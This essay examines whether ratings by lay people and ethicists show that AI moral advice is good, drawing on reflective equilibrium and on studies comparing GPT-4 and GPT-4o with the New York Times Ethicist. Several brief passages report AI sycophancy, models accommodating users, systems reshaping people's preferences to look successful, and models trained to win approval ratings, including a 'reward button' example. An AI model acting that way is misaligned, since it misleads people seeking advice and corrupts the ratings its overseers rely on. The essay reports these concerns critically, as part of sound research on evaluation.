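# Ethicist panels and lay raters as judges of AI moral advice

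## What a rating of moral advice is supposed to show

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give moral advice to anyone who asks. To find out whether the advice is any good, researchers have asked members of the public, clergy and academic philosophers to rate it. In some of the studies, readers liked a model's advice as much as a newspaper ethicist's, or more. Most of the comparisons used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the results may not hold for current models. Whatever the model, the raters usually have no part in the problem and will never have to act on the advice, so it is unclear how much their ratings show about whether it is good for the person who will.

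In an invented case, a man learns that his sister's husband is cheating on her, and he asks a model whether to tell her. The model recommends that he tell her, soon and in private, and gives its reasons. A hundred strangers read his question and the answer, and 80 rate the answer as good.

The strangers are *raters*, people who judge advice about someone else's problem. The brother is the *advice-seeker*, the person who has the problem and would have to act on the advice. The 80 gave their *approval*, a favourable rating or choice made soon after reading. But the brother presumably wants an answer he could live with. An answer has a person's *reflective endorsement* if they would still accept it after learning the relevant facts, hearing the objections and having time to think. A researcher who uses the strangers' approval in place of the brother's reflective endorsement is treating the strangers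 as a *proxy judge*.

### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

This notion of reflection comes mostly from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) starts from "considered judgments", those people make when their moral capacities are least likely to be distorted. He sets aside judgments made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain from the outcome. The person should have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The person then looks for general principles that would account for these judgments, and where a principle and a judgment clash, revises one or the other. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state in which they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which mostly tidies up the person's existing views, from a wide one. In the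 wide version, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background knowledge from fields such as psychology, and may end up with quite different views.

Rawls wanted a theory of justice for whole societies, but his requirements of information, calm, time and consistency with one's other beliefs also apply to the brother's decision. He should know how good his evidence is, and he should not decide on the night he finds out. He should check his answer against what he would want if he were the one married to a cheat, and against what he thinks about promises, if he has made any to his brother-in-law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a version without principles, in which a person only brings judgments into line with one another. This is probably closer to what someone in his position could manage.

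### Why anyone wants a proxy

AI researchers came to this standard through a worry about systems that give people exactly what they ask for. The usual early statement is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but doesn't get him the diamond. In a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition". The full proposal is that a superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever those wishes converge.

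Milder versions of the standard have spread since. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), take human values to be roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". The AI developer Anthropic applies a similar test to people's reliance on its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants those models to have, describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection".

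Kanwal and Tran (2026) formalize the idea in *Constructive Alignment*. Let τ be the whole course of events, including everything an AI system did and how the person responded, and let θ be the person's preferences at the end of it. D(τ; θ) measures how dissatisfied the person is in hindsight. It is high if, by those final preferences, some readily available change to the course of events would have been better, and low if the person stands by what happened. Kanwal and Tran accept only systems that keep D within a set tolerance. For the brother, D would be high if he wished a year later that he had gone to the husband first.

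This differs a little from reflective endorsement as defined above, since hindsight includes luck. The brother might regret sound advice because his sister took the news badly. The final preferences θ also depend partly on the interaction, so a system could lower D by changing the brother's preferences instead of advising him well. To prevent this, Kanwal and Tran want separate limits on how far a system may shift what a person believes and cares about.

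Some papers reject this target. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that there is a hidden common goal for AI to help humanity discover, because people have the thick, particular morality of their own culture. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, makes the more practical objection that testing correctness by what humanity would want requires first solving the whole problem of extrapolating it. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky himself considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was out. These objections apply mostly to the collective version. Working out what one man would want in one decision about his sister is a far smaller task, but it still requires extrapolation, because "there isn't a little display built into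 the back of your neck", as Yudkowsky puts it, from which anyone could read the answer.

Researchers use proxies because the brother's reflective endorsement is hard to observe directly. A researcher would have to find him, make sure he learned the facts and heard the objections, wait, and ask again. Even then, the researcher would see the result of only one choice, since the brother can't both tell his sister and keep quiet. Strangers can compare two answers in a few minutes, and they can do it for hundreds of dilemmas.

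*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes an intermediate option, in which a language model leads users through a reflective dialogue to help them work out their preferences before those preferences guide an AI system. The person whose preferences matter still makes the judgment, but a model directs the reflection. Kanwal and Tran point to decades of decision research in which the way people were asked for a preference helped create it.

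### From a rating to an endorsement

To get from "80 strangers liked it" to "the brother would endorse it on reflection", four things have to hold:

1. The rating responds to the content of the advice and not to its style.
2. The rating responds to the reasons in the advice and not to *verdict match*, which is agreement between the course of action the advice recommends (its *verdict*) and the one the rater already favoured.
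3. The rater's judgment tracks what this particular advice-seeker would conclude.
4. That conclusion would survive further reflection.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Start with style. Suppose the model's answer runs to five warm, well-turned paragraphs, and suppose a second answer gives the same verdict for the same reasons in six blunt sentences. If 80 of the hundred approve of the long one and 50 of the short one, the prose accounts for the 30 extra. The raters may be thoughtful people who resemble the brother closely, and his conclusions may be rock solid, but part of the score is still about the writing. (Kindness in the wording could matter to a man in distress, of course. It just isn't a reason to tell his sister.)

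Suppose everyone reads a blunt version of the answer, with the style removed. Most of the strangers already believed that a wife has a right to know, so they approve when the answer recommends telling her. If the score hardly changes when the answer's reasons are replaced with silly ones, such as that family secrets bring bad luck, the study has only polled the strangers on infidelity. The poll could even be right about the brother, who may firmly hold the majority view himself, but it can't show that the model's reasoning deserves any credit for the score.

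A rater can read carefully and reflect well and still not meet the third condition. Strangers who weigh every reason on its merits may not know that the sister once told her brother that if this ever happened, she would not want to hear it from family. Or they may know everything he knows but care about different things, because he puts loyalty to his sister's stated wishes above candour and they don't. Rawls deliberately sets aside whether the principles behind one person's considered judgments match another's, and for the purposes of his book the opinions of third parties serve "only to clear our own heads". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a standing objection to reflective equilibrium that two people can both follow the method properly and reach conflicting results.

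Outsiders do have advantages, and an older list of tests brings them out. In the 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls requires that the judge be safe from the consequences of the judgment and have nothing personal to gain by it. The strangers pass easily. The brother might not: perhaps he has always disliked the husband, or dreads the row that would follow. But the same list requires a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair chance for everyone concerned to give their side, and the strangers have read a few lines by one man. They have heard nothing from the sister, who has most at stake. (Philosophers have made standards out of both figures, the impartial observer and the better-informed version of the person concerned.)

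Finally, suppose the strangers approve of telling her, and that same evening the brother decides to tell her, for the same reasons. Two weeks later a friend suggests giving the husband a few days to confess first. The brother had not thought of this, and he drops his plan. The raters correctly predicted the conclusion he reached that evening, but he no longer holds it.

Yudkowsky has a rough scale for how much reflection is enough. A short-distance extrapolation is one the person would readily agree with once somebody explained it, a medium-distance one would take extended education and argument, and a long-distance one is something the person could not currently understand. He thinks that people who help their friends should normally stop at the short distance, and that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. Advice about a sister's marriage seems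 to call for short-distance extrapolation, and perhaps a little medium-distance.

Even after reflection, there may be no stable answer. Rawls leaves open whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether a person could reach it, and he allows that the course of reflection may affect where someone ends up. The brother might decide to tell her if he hears from a betrayed wife first, and to stay silent if he hears from a marriage counsellor first. Or he might regret either choice. Yudkowsky calls this second condition "muddle", and where it occurs, there is no reflective endorsement for a rating to predict.

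Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each condition, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent confident that all four hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The advice can still be good if a condition fails. The brother may endorse it anyway, but then the approval and his endorsement agree by luck.

### Two readings of approval

On the more generous reading, approval is weak but real evidence. It only needs to be more common for advice that advice-seekers would endorse than for advice they would reject. Suppose that 80 per cent of the endorsable answers get approval from most of a panel, as do 60 per cent of the others (these figures are made up). A reader who gave the brother's answer a 50 per cent chance of being endorsable should raise that to about 57 per cent on learning that the panel liked it, a modest gain for very little money.

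There is also a philosophical case for listening to the public. Baderin, in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* (2017), argues that public opinion is a better source of considered judgments about cases than philosophers' opinion, because commitments to principle have not tainted it. If so, even verdict match is worth something, since it records what many people think about telling a sister. But its value lies in judgments those people already held, and a researcher could have collected a cleaner sample of them without showing anyone the model's answer.

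Adding raters averages out their individual quirks, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. A panel of ten thousand would give a very precise average rating, even though all of them would have read the same polished paragraphs and missed the same fact about the sister's wishes.

The sceptical reading is that approval measures how persuasive the advice is. Suppose the model had recommended silence instead, argued for it equally well, and won approval from 80 of another hundred strangers. Then the original 80 approvals would be no evidence about whether the brother should speak. In the sum above, the 60 per cent would become 80, and a reader who started at even odds would stay there. Sensible raters could produce this result, because each answer might contain good reasons, and a stranger who sees only one side, well argued, with no stake in the matter and no one to object, has little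 cause to withhold a good mark.

Kanwal and Tran come closest to a general argument for this reading. They argue that measuring how well a system satisfies the preferences people express cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. They are concerned with long interactions, and a stranger reading one answer is a much smaller case, but there too the rating doesn't show whether the answer matched the rater's existing view or produced it. Training adds to the worry because developers already use human evaluations to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a model may have been trained to earn the same kind of rating that a study then gives it. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in 2004 of an AI whose fixed goal is a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them.

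The generous reader can answer that good reasons persuade too, and that it would be odd if an answer's merits made no difference to how people received it. That seems right, so the disagreement is about how much difference they make. Experiments can test this by keeping the polish constant and either reversing the verdict or spoiling the reasons. If approval drops sharply for the worse answer, the strangers were picking up something that could matter to the brother, but if 80 in a hundred still approve, he has learned only that the model writes well.

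## Readers compare language models with the New York Times Ethicist

The Ethicist is a weekly New York Times column in which Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' letters about moral problems. The column is convenient for testing language models because researchers can ask a model to answer the same letters and compare its advice with that of a respected philosopher. Two teams have run sizeable comparisons, and in both, readers rated the model's advice about as highly as Appiah's, or slightly higher.

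### Twenty letters and a sample of Appiah's prose

The first team works at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Its working paper, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), gave early results. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), published in *Scientific Reports*, reported those results again as a pilot study and added a larger experiment.

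The study used 20 letters that the column ran between May and August 2023. The model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not changed since March of that year, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers to these letters in training, although its training text probably included many of his older columns. Some letters are fairly light, such as one about how four friends should share two Taylor Swift tickets, but in another the writer remembers a parent abusing a sibling and wonders whether to say so.

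The researchers told GPT-4 that it was an ethicist answering readers' questions. They asked for three or four long paragraphs in the first person and included one of Appiah's replies, about an inheritance, as a sample of his style. They adjusted the prompt until the format was right, and they report that they did not assess the content of the answers during this process. They then generated one answer to each letter and kept it. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343, which mostly removes length as a *style confound*, a feature of the writing that raises ratings without making the advice better. Warmth and fluency could still have influenced the ratings.

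One letter came from a man of 44 who receives $25,000 a month from a trust fund. For 15 years he has let his spouse, a hard-working doctor, believe that he is a consultant. His family has always advised him to keep quiet, but the secret is wearing on him. GPT-4's answer favours telling the spouse, on the grounds that the spouse might have chosen to work less knowing about the money, and that he took that choice away by hiding it. This is a good point, and probably the central one. But the answer also assures him that his spouse loves him for who he is, not for his wealth, a claim GPT-4 had no basis for, and it doesn't address his family's advice. A rater might give the answer the same usefulness score for its argument, for its reassurance, or because they already thought he should confess.

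### Three panels

The lay panel consisted of 100 people from Prolific, a platform that pays members of the public to take part in studies. The second panel had 69 Wharton MBA students, who volunteered. For the third, the researchers offered $250 each to 18 people they considered experts in ethical decisions: four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics. Seventeen responded.

All gave *blind ratings*, meaning that nobody told them whether a person or a model had written the advice. Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers to a letter and had to choose the more useful one. The average scores below come from the working paper and the shares from the journal article. (The two versions differ slightly in their counts of raters and choices.)

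| Panel | Appiah's average score | GPT-4's average score | Choices that went to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters (Prolific) | 5.05 | 5.06 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51.3% |
| Clergy and academics | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55.5% |

The scores are nearly tied. Meincke and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for some raters being more generous and some letters drawing better answers. In that model, GPT-4 leads by 0.11 of a point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 of a point behind to 0.48 ahead. Any advantage Appiah has with raters like these is therefore probably no more than a quarter of a point. Lay raters supplied well over half of the scores, and experts about 7 per cent.

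When raters had to choose, they picked GPT-4's answer 57 per cent of the time. Only the lay panel's preference was statistically significant on its own. A forced choice can reveal differences too small to show in the scores, because a rater who finds both answers about equally useful still has to pick one, perhaps for its slightly warmer last paragraph.

### What 17 experts can show

The claim that GPT-4's advice was as good as an ethicist's depends largely on the expert panel. In *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), an article in Wharton's own magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke calls the experts "probably the gold standard".

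Only 11 of the experts chose directly between the two answers, and they picked GPT-4's in 61 of 110 choices. Each expert chose about ten times, and a person who dislikes one style of answer will probably dislike it every time, so the choices probably weren't independent. The interval that Meincke and colleagues report allows for this. Converted from odds to percentages, it runs from about 34 to 75 per cent, compared with about 46 to 65 per cent if the choices had been independent. Experts like these might therefore prefer Appiah's answers about two times in three, GPT-4's about three times in four, or anything in between.

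The panel's results make it unlikely that GPT-4's answers were so bad that any trained reader would notice. If they had been, the experts would have chosen Appiah nearly every time, and they would hardly have given GPT-4 an average of 4.92 out of 7. But the article goes further and says the study established that experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable. The panel was too small to establish that, because failing to find a difference among 11 people is weak evidence that there isn't one.

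Terwiesch and Meincke admit that they recruited the expert panel mostly through their own networks, which left out every religion except Christianity and Judaism. They looked for academics mainly outside the United States to reduce the chance that an expert had already read the column. Training in ethics may not make someone a reliable judge of advice, either. Some experts and students wrote that they suspected a machine had produced part of the advice, though the experts found it hard to guess which part.

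### When raters know who wrote the advice

People may find a model's advice useful and still not want it. Psychologists call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*, and Meincke and colleagues designed their main experiment to measure it. The journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the experiment went ahead, an arrangement known as a registered report. The final sample was 642 lay people, each of whom saw five of the same 20 letters. The researchers split them at random into three groups:

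- One group saw only the letters. Asked to put themselves in the writer's shoes and say whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT, they chose the AI in 27.4 per cent of cases.
- Another group saw both answers, with labels giving the source of each, and chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases.
- The last group saw both answers without labels and chose GPT-4's in 53.7 per cent of cases.

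Meincke and colleagues read the main result, a rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent, as people overcoming their aversion once they see how good the advice is. But the question also changed between the two groups. The first group said whom they would rather have advice from, while the second said which of two texts was more useful to the reader. A person can, without contradiction, prefer to talk to a doctor and think that a leaflet explains the illness better. In the registered plan, the second question was worded more like the first. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge the change and concede that it may account for some of the rise.

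The comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered the same question about the same texts. GPT-4 did about seven percentage points worse with labels. The article describes this as people marking advice down because an AI wrote it, but by the estimates in its table of usefulness scores, the labels lowered GPT-4's average score by about 0.15 of a point and raised Appiah's by about 0.24. More than half of the shift may therefore come from respect for a human expert. The estimates are rough, since different people gave the two sets of scores, but "algorithm aversion" seems to describe only part of the effect.

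A programming error also removed the attention checks that should have followed each letter. The only remaining check was a question at the start that asked participants to write the sum of three and two. Meincke and colleagues expect that careless answers added noise and made the effects look smaller, which is reasonable because random clicking pulls every choice towards 50 per cent. This might partly explain why lay raters who didn't know the source chose GPT-4 59.6 per cent of the time in the pilot and only 53.7 per cent here. Chance or timing could also explain the difference. The team ran its studies in 2023 and 2025, and by 2025 many more people had read a lot of chatbot prose.

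The 53.7 per cent average also covers large differences between letters. The article's estimate of the spread implies that, for about two thirds of letters like these, a typical rater has a 39 to 69 per cent chance of choosing GPT-4's answer. Raters clearly preferred Appiah's answers to some letters.

The main result reversed for four letters, where people who saw the labelled answers were less inclined towards the AI than people who saw only the letter. Meincke and colleagues mention two of them, one about moving unattended gear on a beach and one about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. If they kept the working paper's numbering, the other two were about a stolen bicycle and a college department chair's use of ChatGPT. Meincke and colleagues suggest that these problems are less emotional than the rest, and that Appiah told the writers plainly what to do while GPT-4 stayed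 abstract. They looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is only a hypothesis. If it is right, GPT-4's answers would do better with readers who want comfort than with readers who want a verdict.

The most serious problem is how Meincke and colleagues define "quality". They define it as perceived usefulness, or as preference when raters choose, and then write of people coming round once the "high quality" of the advice is evident. By that definition, evident quality just means that people liked what they read. They acknowledge as a limitation that raters judged the usefulness of the advice and its delivery together, and they leave it to future research to separate the substance from smooth and persuasive writing. The prompt based on Appiah's style was supposed to help with this, and probably did, but a model can copy Appiah's format and still write more soothingly than he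 does.

Other research on aversion suggests that how much people say they trust an adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences them. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that, in work by Myers and Everett (2025), people expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, judging actions by their overall consequences, and trusted them less because of this. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. Yet participants moved their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a person.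 If that is typical, hiding the source of advice removes one bias from its ratings, but raters may still ignore the argument.

### GPT-4o and fifty dilemmas

Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray published the other comparison, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, in 2025, also in Scientific Reports. In their first study, which did not involve Appiah, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgments, some by GPT-3.5-turbo and some by other people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments slightly more often.

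In the second study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct", according to the paper's abstract (reprinted in March 2025 on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care). The Decoder reports that they saw no significant difference in nuance.

Dillion and colleagues checked for a style confound and found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah. This could explain part of its lead, though apparently not all of it. Raters didn't know that some of the advice came from an AI, but they could often recognize the AI's text. This may have lowered GPT-4o's ratings, if guessing the source affects raters much as the label did in the Wharton experiment.

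Meincke and colleagues raise a different worry about this study. GPT-4o's training data covers the period when at least some of the columns were published, so it may have included Appiah's answers to the same letters. In the worst case, raters were comparing Appiah's answers with friendlier paraphrases of them. The Wharton pilot avoided this problem by using only letters newer than the model.

The paper's claims became more modest between the preprint and the journal version. According to the preprint's title, GPT-4o outperformed an expert ethicist "in providing moral guidance", and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the preprint's claim that language models have in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. In the journal's title, GPT-4o "rivals" the ethicist in "perceived" expertise. Later descriptions have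 been less careful. The Decoder's headline refers to "human experts", although the only expert was a columnist. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) credits GPT-4o with beating both Appiah and a representative sample of Americans, but by The Decoder's account, the model compared with ordinary Americans was GPT-3.5-turbo. The Wharton article makes the same error.

### Objections from Marcus and Gantman

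Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average crowd worker's casual judgment is more reliable than Appiah's. He told Scientific American that moral dilemmas usually have no straightforward right answer, and that someone who reads quickly might have trouble accepting a conclusion Appiah had thought about at length.

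The times that Terwiesch and Meincke recorded give him some support. Lay raters in the group that chose between two answers took a median of 29 minutes over about ten letters, or a little under three minutes per letter. The two answers together come to some 670 words, which take more than two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the raters had to read the letter first, so few of them can have stopped to think. The experts took nearly four minutes per letter, which is still far too short for *reflective endorsement*, since that requires time, facts and objections.

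Terwiesch and Meincke anticipated a cruder version of this complaint, that monkeys throwing darts would also have produced a tie. They reply that random answers wouldn't have produced the significant preference found among lay raters, the group most likely to answer carelessly. That seems right, and it shows that lay raters were responding to something in GPT-4's answers. But Marcus doubts that they were responding to the soundness of the advice, and the preference doesn't show that they were. Terwiesch and Meincke's other defence is the expert panel, which has the limits already described.

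Marcus's objection gives a reason to distrust the crowd's preference for the model, but no reason to think that Appiah's answers were better. Long and earnest thought is a sign of good advice, as is a high rating, but neither guarantees it.

Terwiesch, one of the Wharton authors, acknowledged to Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's moral advice from its delivery, since a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good. He told Knowledge at Wharton that Appiah, in an email exchange, had attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training. Terwiesch said he agreed.

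An answer close to the cultural average, or what most people already believe, will offend few people and so get a respectable average rating. Terwiesch and Meincke list this as a limitation of their method, because averaging penalizes controversial advice. They suggest that a person might be better served by two answers, one that deserves a 1 and one that deserves a 7, than by a single answer at 5, because the person can easily ignore the bad one. They add that GPT-4's ratings might follow directly from its training, in which human feedback probably rewarded agreeable answers.

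Ana Gantman, a psychologist at Brooklyn College, comes at the studies from research on advice. In Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, she argues that people do not always recognize good advice when they get it. They are more likely to follow advisers who seem expert, but seeming expert and being expert can come apart, and even real experts may advise badly. She cites experiments in which people learned a word-search game. Those who got advice from the top scorers did no better than those whose advice came from low scorers. She also warns that moral claims feel like facts, so that advice with a lot of moral justification can be especially compelling. This fits rather well with the moral language in GPT-4o's answers. (She describes raters as finding the model's answers more nuanced than Appiah's, which is at odds with The Decoder's account of the results.)

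Gantman also points out that models can give contradictory moral advice when the wording of a question changes. The Wharton team generated only one answer per letter, so its ratings can't measure how much the advice would have varied. Her last objection is that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction. That is probably true, but it applies equally to newspaper columns and chatbots.

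Neither team seems to have answered Gantman directly, though both have at times limited their claims to how people perceive the advice, and her main point doesn't apply to those claims. Dillion and colleagues put the word "perceived" in their title. In an earlier interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton researchers said that they measured usefulness "in the eyes of" laypeople, students and experts, and claimed "nothing more, nothing less". By 2026 Terwiesch was making a much stronger claim to the same magazine, that everyone now has access to "the highest quality ethical advice". The psychologist Maximilian Maier makes the same distinction as Gantman. He told PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that people may rate models' advice above an expert ethicist's without the advice being any sounder.

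### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either comparison with a 2026 model. The Wharton researchers told Knowledge at Wharton only that they would be curious to see whether the results would change. Newer models would not necessarily get higher ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts who rated advice on well-being scored GPT-5 slightly below GPT-4o on almost every measure.

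*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update, but it compares a newer model with lay people instead of an ethicist. The researchers told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told people truthfully whether their adviser was human or AI. Participants rated GPT-5.5 as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. They also rated it higher for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

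These raters were judging advice about their own decision, and although they approved of it, their behavior changed very little. They pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and the differences were not significant. The comparison was uneven in some ways, since GPT-5.5 wrote 525 words per conversation while the human advisers wrote 65, and over a third of the people who had a human adviser did not believe the adviser was human.

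When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers conclude that the model came to resemble its users by accommodating them. An Ethicist panel that rates one finished answer to one letter cannot detect this accommodation.

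### Verdicts and letter-writers

Raters in the Wharton experiments were not asked what they would have advised before they saw an answer, so any of their ratings may reflect whether the answer matched the verdict they already held. The agreement that Dillion and colleagues found with GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't settle this, because a rater who agrees with a judgment after reading a good explanation may have already held that view or may have just adopted it.

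The Wharton article also doesn't report how often GPT-4 and Appiah recommended the same thing. A preference between two answers that agree can only be about the reasons or the writing, but when the answers disagree, raters may simply prefer the recommendation they agree with. If Appiah had told the man with the trust fund to respect his family's wishes and keep the secret, raters who think spouses should be honest about money would have chosen GPT-4's answer, however well Appiah argued. Sorting the 20 letters by whether the recommendations agreed would have taken little work and made the 57 per cent much easier to interpret.

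Terwiesch and Meincke also did not ask the letter writers to rate the advice. They say that advice should be measured by how useful it seems to the person facing the dilemma, and that ideally they would have contacted that person. But readers write to the column anonymously, and each could have supplied only one evaluation per answer, which would have left the researchers with very little data. They instead asked raters to imagine that the problem was their own, so the raters are *proxy judges* by the researchers' own standard.

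This may work well enough for the letter about Taylor Swift tickets. Another of the 20 letters came from a man raising three adopted grandchildren while his wife lives in an institution because of her health. He asks whether he may begin a new relationship. The lay panel's median age was 34, and to judge the answers as he would, a rater has to work out from a few paragraphs what he owes his wife, what the children would think and how lonely he is. Neither team knows whether he took Appiah's advice, and he has presumably never seen GPT-4's.

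## Moral Turing tests and raters' agreement with the verdict

The Ethicist comparisons don't show whether raters liked an answer because it gave the advice they would have given. Moral Turing tests, a related group of experiments, give some evidence on this because their raters also said whether they agreed with what they read.

### From passing as human to giving better answers

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) adapted it into a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is only about morality and the machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than they would by chance. The test is attractive because nobody has to decide first which ethical theory is correct.

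Allen and his co-authors saw a flaw in this test. Judges might identify a machine because it consistently behaved better than a person would. So they also described a *comparative moral Turing test*, in which the judge reads about what a person and a machine did, without clues to which is which, and says whether one of them is less moral. The machine passes unless judges find it less moral than the person. The Ethicist studies resemble this version, but they compare advice instead of actions and use a distinguished columnist instead of an ordinary person.

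The comparative version of the moral Turing test brings back the ethical disagreement that the first version was meant to avoid. A judge needs some standard to call one answer more moral, and the easiest one to use is the judge's own view of the case.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (2020) that even Turing's original game tests the judge's response, not the machine's behaviour. She notes that a fooled judge may simply be gullible. On her reading, Turing took intelligence to be a *response-dependent* concept, like colour. Just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted conversation.

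Proudfoot lists goodness among the usual examples of such concepts. If good advice worked like this, a panel's approval would be more than a stand-in for quality: it would be what quality consists in, as long as the judges and the conditions were the right ones. But then everything depends on which judges and conditions those are. Reflective endorsement amounts to one strict answer, and a stranger who has two paragraphs to read and a survey to finish is a long way from it. (Philosophers still argue about the moral version. Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends it, and he published a further defence in 2025.)

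### GPT-4 against philosophy students

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first study to try either version systematically on a language model. It used ten short scenarios. Five involve a clear moral wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five only break a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer to each scenario. They asked GPT-4 the same question and kept its first answer. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though they had told GPT-4 to be brief.

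The raters were a representative sample of American adults. The abstract lists 299, the number who finished the survey, but 13 failed attention or comprehension checks, so the results come from 286. They saw each pair of answers side by side, without being told that a computer had written any of them, and answered ten questions about each pair, such as which answer they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous. They could also say they had no preference. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the answers, only seven people suggested an AI.

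GPT-4 won on seven of the ten questions. The table shows how many more of the ten pairs GPT-4 won, on average, than the students did.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Rater agrees more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| More fair | 1.12 |
| A better person | 1.08 |

On compassion, emotion and bias there was no reliable difference.

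Agreement is one of GPT-4's largest leads, and Aharoni and colleagues also average all ten questions into a single "quality" score, so agreeing with an answer counts towards its quality. Raters who favoured an answer on one question also tended to favour it on the others, as one would expect if they formed a single overall impression and repeated it ten times. That impression could have started anywhere. Raters may have agreed with an answer because they thought it intelligent, or the other way round.

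GPT-4's lead was about twice as large on moral wrongs as on breaches of convention, which counts against verdict match as the main explanation. Nearly everybody thinks that armed robbery is wrong, and in the example pair that Aharoni and colleagues print, the student and GPT-4 both condemn it. A rater who agrees with both verdicts has to choose between the answers on other grounds. People disagree more about conventions such as what to wear to a funeral, so verdict match could have helped GPT-4 more there, yet its lead was smaller. Raters in this study were probably responding mostly to the reasons or the prose.

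The human answers also came from beginners. They were the best of 68, but beating them is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do against people with serious training in ethics. The two researchers who picked the answers considered how much they agreed with each one, which if anything should have helped the students.

In the second part, the researchers told the raters that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Their accuracy was about 71 per cent overall, ranging from 58 per cent for a scenario about setting a fire to 82 per cent for one about trying on a shirt in a store. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, although it passed the comparative one.

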